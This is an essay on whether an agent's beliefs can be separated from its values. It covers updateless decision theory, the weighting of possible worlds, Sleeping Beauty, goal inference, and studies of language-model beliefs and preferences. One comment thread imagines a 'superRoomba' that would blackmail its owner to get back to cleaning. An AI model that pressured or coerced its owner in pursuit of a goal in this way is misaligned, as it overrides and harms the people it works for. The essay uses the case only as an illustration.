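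In Dai's fruit-box example, a coin lands heads in world P1 and tails in world P2, and ⟨apple, orange⟩ means an apple on heads and an orange on tails. A UDT agent may prefer both ⟨apple, orange⟩ and ⟨orange, apple⟩ to either ⟨apple, apple⟩ or ⟨orange, orange⟩. It will pay a penny for an opaque box whose fruit depends on the coin, and it does not mind which fruit goes with heads. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai said that we could not describe such an agent as having a belief about whether the real world is P1 or P2. The independence axiom rules out preferring both mixed pairs to both matching pairs, so no probabilities for the two worlds fit this agent's preferences.

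It is less clear why anyone would want to be like this. A commenter observed that choosing at random is a good way to get variety only if you have to decide under amnesia or coordinate without communicating. The vaccine game meets that condition, because both copies exist and they cannot talk. But if the coin lands only one way, it is odd to care that you would have eaten a different fruit had it landed the other way. A preference for variety makes more sense if both worlds are real.

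Nesov disagreed that a UDT agent lacks beliefs. He thought belief corresponds to an agent's state of knowledge, meaning the evidence it has received, and a UDT agent has such a state because its output depends on its input. An ordinary expected utility maximizer also has a prior (the probabilities it starts with) and a utility function. Neither changes as the agent learns, so Nesov grouped both with values. Dai conceded that UDT has a split between beliefs and values, but said it falls in a very different place from the usual one. The agent has beliefs about mathematical facts, such as what Omega's prediction program will return, but not about empirical ones.

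The same point helps with the objection to Kendiukhov's post, that an updateless agent may still obey Independence when it ranks complete policies. In Dai's original version, the objection is correct for mathematical uncertainty, because the agent averages over the vectors it is unsure about. But the averaging does not restore Independence between worlds, because the utility function can still reward ⟨apple, orange⟩ for its variety. Dai had called the averaging a placeholder until someone found the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty. In 2026 he said that, as far as he knew, the problem was still open.

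### Weights as degrees of caring

When Omega asks for the $100, the agent can see that the coin landed heads, yet tails still has a weight of one half in its decision. This weight cannot be the agent's current probability of tails. We could call it the agent's probability from before the flip, but that doesn't explain the weights an agent gives to whole possible worlds before it has observed anything. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (December 2009), Dai described four interpretations of those weights, all of which he had considered or held at some point.

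| What the weight on a world means | Dai's difficulty with it |
|---|---|
| Only one world is real, and the weight is a belief about which | We know nothing about what makes one world real, and most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky to be alive |
| All worlds are real, and the weight is a belief about which one I am in | Before observing anything I have no reason to favour one world, but the weights cannot all be equal |
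| Worlds are real to different degrees, and the weight is the degree | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about how they came to be so |
| All worlds are real, and the weight is how much I care about each | It seems arbitrary which worlds I care about |

Any particular set of weights contains information, even though the weights are supposed to express total ignorance. Dai's example was the universal distribution, which gives each world the probability that a universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program) would produce it from random input. This favours simple worlds, because a short program is more likely to turn up by chance than a long one. But there are many universal Turing machines, each favouring somewhat different worlds, and an ignorant agent has no basis for choosing among them. Evolution may have given us sensible starting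 weights, but Dai replied that we would then have to ask where evolution's own starting weights came from.

He leaned towards the last reading, which treats the weights as a *caring measure*, because arbitrariness is easier to tolerate in values than in beliefs. He admitted that, from another point of view, this just adds one more hard problem about values.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves had already interpreted the probabilities of quantum mechanics this way in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003). The paper discusses the Everett or "many-worlds" interpretation, on which a measurement splits the world into branches and every possible outcome happens in some branch. A physicist who accepts this knows exactly what will happen, including to herself, so she seems to have no uncertainty for a probability to measure. Greaves answered that the physicist should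 care about all her future selves, and that the "probabilities" in her decisions measure how much she cares about each branch.

Greaves thought these degrees should equal the squared amplitudes, the numbers physicists normally use as the probabilities of outcomes, rather than depend on taste. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace had tried to prove that a rational agent must act as if this rule were true. Their proof assumes that such an agent is indifferent between bets that differ only in how the apparatus carries out the measurement. Greaves thought this assumption lost its intuitive support once there was no uncertainty about the outcome, and she proposed accepting the rule as a basic principle of rational action.

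Probabilities are also used to test theories, and Greaves took this use seriously. We count an experiment as evidence for quantum theory because the theory gave a high probability to results like the ones we saw. If every result happens somewhere, a theory that just lists the results predicts little more than that anything is possible. A physicist can use what she cares about to decide how to act, but it is harder to see how she could use it to decide which theory the evidence supports. Greaves relied here on an account of confirmation that she thought plausible but not self-evident.

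In Dai's version, no physical law fixes the weights, so a commenter asked why he should not adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything works out for him. Dai replied that people do not in fact care only about such worlds, and that the proposal was like changing your utility function to give everything infinite utility. He also asked the commenter to imagine a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If the commenter would not then put all his money into lottery tickets, Dai said, he already cared more about simple worlds. The commenter agreed that this was a good point, but said that he also remembered wishing for things and not getting them. That memory counts against worlds in which wishes have always come true, but not against worlds in which they start coming true tomorrow, so he still needs some other reason to neglect those.

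### Sleeping Beauty

If weights express caring, an apparent disagreement about odds can be a disagreement about values. A commenter on Dai's original question gave an example. Suppose you have just split into 1,000,001 copies, with a million in one hotel and one in another. The chance that you are the copy on your own is negligible if you care about every copy equally, but 50% if you care about the two hotels equally.

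David Matolcsi, a mathematician by training, gives a more precise case in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), the first post of a LessWrong sequence. He starts from the idea that your probability for an event is the odds at which you would take either side of a bet on it. Money makes a poor stake for the same reason that Mr. Smith's bets did not reveal his beliefs. Even if you think hyperinflation is likely, you might prefer a bet that pays one dollar if it doesn't happen to a bet that pays ten dollars if it does. So Matolcsi uses pieces of chocolate instead, and applies this to a well-known puzzle.

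Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? "Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair. "Thirders" say 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads.

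Suppose Beauty chooses between two bets each time she wakes. One gives her a chocolate if the coin landed heads. The other gives her a chocolate if a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh each time, is below *p*. Her probability of heads is the *p* that makes her indifferent between the bets. Betting on heads gives her one chocolate with probability 1/2, so it is worth 1/2.

If two chocolates are worth twice as much as one, even though she forgets them, the random number is worth *p* after heads and 2*p* after tails. She is indifferent when

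½*p* + ½(2*p*) = ½, which gives *p* = 1/3.

But she may think that having the same experience twice, and forgetting it both times, is no better than having it once. After tails, all that matters then is whether she gets at least one chocolate, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)². She is indifferent when

½*p* + ½(1 − (1 − *p*)²) = ½.

This simplifies to *p*² − 3*p* + 1 = 0, so *p* = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. If the second chocolate is worth half as much as the first, the answer is about 0.354. Beauty has the same evidence about the coin in every case, and her "probability" changes only with how she values a repeated experience.

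The answer also depends on the details of the bet. If the researchers draw one random number and use it at both wakings, a Beauty who places no value on the repetition will get her chocolate with probability *p* however the coin lands. She is then indifferent when *p* is 1/2, which is the halfers' answer.

Matolcsi also tries a stake that does not depend on Beauty's experiences, a happy planet that appears somewhere far away. This brings the answer back to 1/3, and he finds it a good enough definition of probability for everyday questions about rain or inflation. It fails for questions such as whether we live in a simulation, because one would have to specify whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. He declines to give probabilities for such questions and asks what decision is at stake.

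A commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept* objected that probabilities leave out utilities on purpose, so that they work with every utility function, and saw no reason to define them by bets. *Beauty and the Bets*, another LessWrong post, likewise denies that learning about a betting scheme should change anyone's credence. It argues that halfers and thirders who reason correctly accept the same odds. Suppose Beauty can bet at each waking, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails. A halfer, knowing she will lose twice if the coin lands tails, calculates ½ × $2 − ½ × $2 = 0. A thirder calculates ⅓ × $2 − ⅔ × $1 = 0. Both are indifferent, so the bet cannot show which of them is right about the coin.

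One can take this as evidence that credence is more than betting, or that there is nothing left to disagree about. Stuart Armstrong, who developed Anthropic Decision Theory for such cases, found that a few principles settle what Beauty should do in the different versions of the puzzle once her decision is completely specified. This makes the second view attractive to anyone who wants probabilities only as a guide to action, but less so to someone who, like Greaves's physicist, also needs them to weigh evidence.

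### Reality fluid

Many people feel that a caring measure gives up too much. *PSA*, a 2026 LessWrong post about how to weight possible worlds, calls it unmotivated, because our probabilities should not depend entirely on our preferences. Matolcsi has some sympathy for this objection. If a friend thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, Matolcsi does not want to treat that as a taste, like preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate. Yet if weights are degrees of caring, it is hard to tell the friend that he is mistaken, because he may just care a great deal about worlds where Bigfoot is there.

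The main rival is Dai's third reading, which says that some worlds are more real than others. Its supporters sometimes say that the more real worlds contain more "reality fluid", and usually hold that simpler worlds have more of it. On this reading, the weights are facts, and the friend is wrong about them. But simplicity depends on the choice of Turing machine, and on some contrived machine "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" is a very short program. The choice matters less as evidence accumulates, but anyone deciding whether to open the door has only limited evidence. Matolcsi also objects that we could never detect the fluid, since a person who walked into a less real part of the room would notice nothing.

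The rule has stranger results when applied to places within a world. A place that is easy to describe gets more weight, so a civilization could make itself more real by building the largest golden obelisk in the universe, because "next to the largest obelisk" is a short description. *PSA* suggests dropping weights and adding up everything that happens in all possible worlds, using number systems in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. As the post acknowledges, the total would then probably depend on the order of addition, which someone would have to choose.

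Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026) keeps the caring measure and tries to explain why it need not lead to strange behaviour. He guesses that only 0.1% of his concern goes to worlds because they are mathematically simple. The rest goes to many other kinds of world, such as very dramatic ones. But a dramatic world would probably not look like ours, where everything falls at the same rate and no dragon defies gravity. He therefore guesses that he can act on only 0.1% of his concern for other kinds of world from an orderly-looking place like this one, and he divides this by four because any story about how he could do so is strained. That leaves about 0.025%, against 0.1% for the simple worlds, so four fifths of his influence is over simple worlds. He raises this share to 99% after allowing for the importance of the present period and for having no idea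 what would help a dramatic world.

He admits that he more or less made these numbers up. Using them, he acts almost exactly like someone who believes that ordinary physics is true, except that he calls his grandparents a little more often. But the calculation still depends on a belief about what dramatic worlds are like and how rarely they would look orderly from inside. This is close to the kind of belief about world programs that Dai's agent still needs.

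## What fixes the split in a real mind, and what does that mean for AI goals?

An agent's choices don't determine which part of its preferences is belief, so Dai and several commenters looked at what a working mind would need. In the comments on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai suggested that the usual split into probabilities and utilities saves effort. When evidence arrives, an agent adjusts the probability of each possibility according to how well that possibility predicted the evidence. It can leave the utilities alone, because the evidence doesn't change how good a fully described outcome is. An agent that stores probabilities and Nesov's shouldness, which is probability multiplied by utility, has to adjust both, so it does twice as much updating.

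This explains why a mind might store one probability function and one utility function, but not which ones. Two different splits fit the preferences of Eve, who was waiting to hear from a journal, and either would leave her only one function to update. Dai's other suggestion, a guess about evolution, addresses this. He thought natural selection would have pushed people towards the same starting probabilities and moved as many of their differences as possible into their utilities, because this makes it easier to share information. If we started from the same probabilities and you trust me, I can tell you my conclusion without the evidence behind it. A mind would have no such reason to prefer one split over another if it had nobody to talk to.

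Another commenter argued that beliefs free of values make better building blocks for planning, inference and counterfactual reasoning. An example from the comments on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, a LessWrong post, shows what can go wrong without them. A founder's startup has a 10% chance of making $9 billion, but she would find it more comfortable to believe it has a 90% chance of making $1 billion. Both beliefs give the startup an expected value of $900 million. She then gets evidence that is twice as likely if the startup will succeed as if it will fail. If she started from the true 10%, her estimate would rise to about 18%, and the startup would be worth $1.64 billion. If she started from the comfortable 90%, it would rise only to about 95%, and she would value the startup at $0.95 billion. If a buyer then offers $1 billion, the comfortable belief will lead her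 to sell when she should not.

She could avoid this mistake by adjusting her other utilities, as we did for the walker in the rain. She would have to value money from a sale at a ninth as much if the startup was going to succeed and nine times as much if it was going to fail. The buyer's $1 billion would then be worth about $0.58 billion to her, and she would turn it down. But she would also have to revalue everything else she might compare with the startup, including her salary and her holidays, and repeat this for every other probability she distorted. If she didn't distort her probabilities, she could value a dollar the same way in every decision.

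### Dogs, springs and Roombas

The thread on Dai's question also considered simpler systems. Suppose a dog barks, someone immediately pokes it with a hot poker, and it barks less afterward. One commenter said that the dog had come to value barking less. Another replied that its values had not changed; it had always wanted to avoid pain, and it had learned that barking leads to pain. The first commenter answered that the simplest biological mechanism would weaken the connections that trigger barking, which would lower the shouldness of barking without storing anything that is clearly a belief or a value.

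If the point of the split is to make beliefs reusable, we can tell these accounts apart. A dog that believes barking brings the poker might bark again as soon as a drug numbed it to pain, whereas a dog with weakened connections would stay quiet until it was retrained. The two accounts therefore disagree about a fact, but we can't settle it just by observing that the dog barks less.

A weight on a spring has no split between beliefs and values. If you pull the weight away from its resting position, the force in the spring both carries the information that the weight has moved and pulls it back. The commenter who gave this example asked where the distinction begins between a spring and a person.

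One commenter proposed an answer by comparing a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that keeps spinning its wheels when someone lifts it off the floor, with an imagined "superRoomba" whose model of the world includes itself. The superRoomba would consider whether someone had picked it up, check with an inertial sensor, and find a way back to the floor, by blackmailing its owner if necessary. The commenter would test both machines by tricking them. If you replace the suction part with a can of black spray paint, a Roomba will paint the floor black, while a superRoomba will work out what you have done and still end up with a clean floor.

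Another commenter objected that small improvements could turn the Roomba into the superRoomba. The first might be a sensor that stops the wheels when nothing is pressing on them, which hardly amounts to having beliefs. So the distinction may be a matter of degree. Still, the tricks test for a real difference between machines, whereas we can describe any machine, even a thermostat, as maximizing some utility function.

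### Do people separate them?

One commenter doubted that people divide their thoughts into beliefs and values. People can tell the two apart if someone points out the difference, but the commenter thought that they usually just label things good or bad, and that the label covers both. For example, someone who thinks global warming is unlikely to do much harm, but supports high carbon taxes as insurance, will have trouble making others understand this position. Another commenter admitted to adopting beliefs without evidence to make friends with people who held them.

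Such cases show that people's values influence their beliefs, not that people have no beliefs. But they make it harder to say exactly what a person believes. A person's opinions may also be too vague for exact probabilities. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a January 2025 post that links to Dai's, argues against "precise Bayesianism", the view that rational beliefs should be exact probabilities.

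According to the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. David Lewis argued in 1988 that this thesis conflicts with Bayesian decision theory. He assumed that how much she desires something does not depend on how likely she thinks it is. Together with the thesis, this assumption implies that learning that something is true can never change her confidence that it is good, but Lewis showed that ordinary updating sometimes does change it.

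*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) rejects Lewis's assumption, because in Jeffrey's theory the news that something is true becomes less welcome as you grow surer of it. But the paper raises another objection to the thesis. Suppose two friends fall overboard, and you are almost certain that it would be good to save each of them. You want to save both about twice as much as you want to save one, but you cannot be twice as certain that saving both would be good. The paper therefore lets goodness come in degrees and matches desire to *expected* goodness. This version is consistent with decision theory, but it means that anyone who wants to correct a person's beliefs must also decide whether to correct their beliefs about what is good.

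### Correcting April and Autumn

CEV would have to make such decisions, because it changes people's beliefs and keeps their values. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires who fund AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. April thinks the research has a 10% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn thinks the chance is only 0.001%, but moral arguments about the long-term future have convinced her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Suppose an AI finds that the true chance is 1%.

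| | Chance of success | Value of success (lives) | Expected lives | Expected lives at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 10% | 10 billion | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Autumn | 0.001% | 100 trillion | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

April and Autumn make the same funding decisions before the correction. Afterwards, they differ by a factor of ten thousand. If they could save 500 million lives by spending the money on something else, only April would now switch. An AI that mistook one for the other would badly misjudge what she would want after the correction.

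This is why Dai would not accept Nesov's point that the choice of representation does not affect behaviour. That holds only until someone changes one part of the representation and keeps the other, as CEV would.

Eve's case shows that assuming an outcome is worth the same in every state does not solve the problem. Both of her splits make her indifferent between "a revision" and "accepted or rejected". Now suppose she learns that acceptance and rejection are equally likely. With her original probabilities, she already believed this, so she stays indifferent. With the more optimistic ones, which made acceptance three times as likely as rejection, the value of "accepted or rejected" falls from 3/4 to 1/2, so she now prefers a revision.

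April and Autumn are easier to tell apart, because we could ask them what changed their minds. We could also show them new evidence that is a hundred times as likely if the research will work as if it won't. April's expected number of lives would then rise to about 9 billion, and Autumn's to about 100 billion. But this reveals their beliefs only if we assume that the lives they could save in other ways matter equally to them whether or not the research works. The founder's distorted probabilities persisted after new evidence because she dropped the same assumption about money.

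The problem also arises outside CEV. An AI that did what its user would have wanted would have to add knowledge that the user lacks without changing what the user wants. In July 2024, comments linking to Dai's question appeared under two LessWrong posts, *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"* and *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

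People who try to work out an AI system's goals from its behaviour face the same ambiguity. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, defined belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. On these definitions, we need to know one to work out the other. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the value of a move to a player with fixed preferences still depends on how the player expects a partner to respond. A selfish-looking move might therefore come from selfishness or from distrust of the partner.

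The best-known result on this problem comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper describes an agent with a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. It shows that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward.

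We would normally choose among such possibilities by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this fails because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. The agent might want nothing and act by rote, want exactly what it does at every moment, or always choose what it likes least. Each of these is only slightly more complex than a description of the behaviour itself, while a sensible account of a person's goals and biases is more complicated. For every sensible account, there is also a similarly complex one in which the agent has the opposite goals but plans as if its goals were reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need assumptions about what agents want or how they plan, which observation alone cannot supply.

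One way to get such assumptions, described in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), is to study how people behave in tasks whose goals we already know. For example, if we know that drivers do not want to hit obstacles, we can treat collisions as a sign of poor driving. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem from an agent's goals to its whole model of the world. Several models may fit the same behaviour but lead to different actions in new conditions.

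### Language models

Researchers can ask a language model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, as many times as they like, but many studies have looked only at preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of outcomes and assigned each outcome a utility that fitted the choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used this procedure on seven models and four kinds of outcome. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the models rank outcomes consistently. But a model may prefer one policy to another because of what it expects the policy to do, so the utilities can reflect its beliefs as well as its values.

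Choices under uncertainty do not easily remove those beliefs. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) built a statistical model with separate parameters for an agent's beliefs, its utilities and how reliably it picks the best option. In simulations, Helzner could estimate the reliability well, but not the beliefs and utilities, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Adding lotteries with stated odds reduced the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1% for the same number of choices, although such lotteries should in principle isolate the utilities, much as Karni and Schmeidler proposed for Mr. Smith.

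Another approach is to ask a model what it believes and check whether it acts accordingly. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with medical diagnoses. If a model's stated probability includes everything it knows about whether a patient is ill, its decision should give us no further clue about the illness. The decisions did give further clues, but only small ones for the strongest models. The test assumes nothing about how bad a model considers each kind of error, so it cannot fix the scale of the model's beliefs. Suppose a model always states twice the odds of illness that it acts on. It could still pass, because its decisions would also fit someone who believed the doubled odds and minded a missed illness half as much.

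Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that the most capable models behave as if one belief lies behind many kinds of answer. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions or bets. They inferred a single number from some of its answers and used it to predict the others. For capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was worded as a bet.

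Capable models thus seem to have the reusable beliefs that Dai's commenter described, but small models often don't. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on the same evidence with different payoffs. In one case, the models judged whether a student would drop out, while the costs of offering unnecessary support and of failing to help in time varied. Mentioning payoffs shifted the models' stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation. When the models answered without working through the problem first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. The researchers then trained the models to repeat their original probabilities and choose accordingly, which reduced the shift to between 2 and 12 points. So a system can make decisions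 without keeping beliefs and payoffs separate, and can learn to separate them better.

Correcting a model's beliefs without changing its values is harder. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked four models to diagnose patients or defer the decision, and separately to state the probability of illness. From these answers, they calculated how costly each model seemed to consider a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. (The models' own descriptions of these costs fitted only 24–58% of their decisions, compared with 61–82% for the calculated costs.)

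The researchers then gave the models the correct probabilities. If this had changed only the models' beliefs, the calculated costs should have predicted how much their decisions would improve, but the predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26. Allowing the costs to change as well raised it to 0.75, although some of this increase was inevitable because the researchers had calculated the new costs from the decisions they were trying to explain. When given a probability, the models acted as if deferring had become more costly. This happened even when the probability was their own earlier estimate, so their apparent values changed without their learning anything new.

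Beliefs and values might still be separate inside the models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe to predict the utilities of tasks from the internal activity of two models. Since those utilities came from the models' choices between tasks, the probe may pick up beliefs along with values. *The Value Axis* (2026) identified a direction in a model's internal activity that seems to track how well things are going. The researchers trained 50 models to prefer a particular word to a few random alternatives. The preferred word activated this direction most strongly in 21% of trials before the training and 36.2% afterwards. But artificially increasing activity along the same direction also made a model say it was more confident. The direction therefore looks less like a separate store of values than like the dog's weakened connections, which combined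 what the dog had learned with what it wanted.
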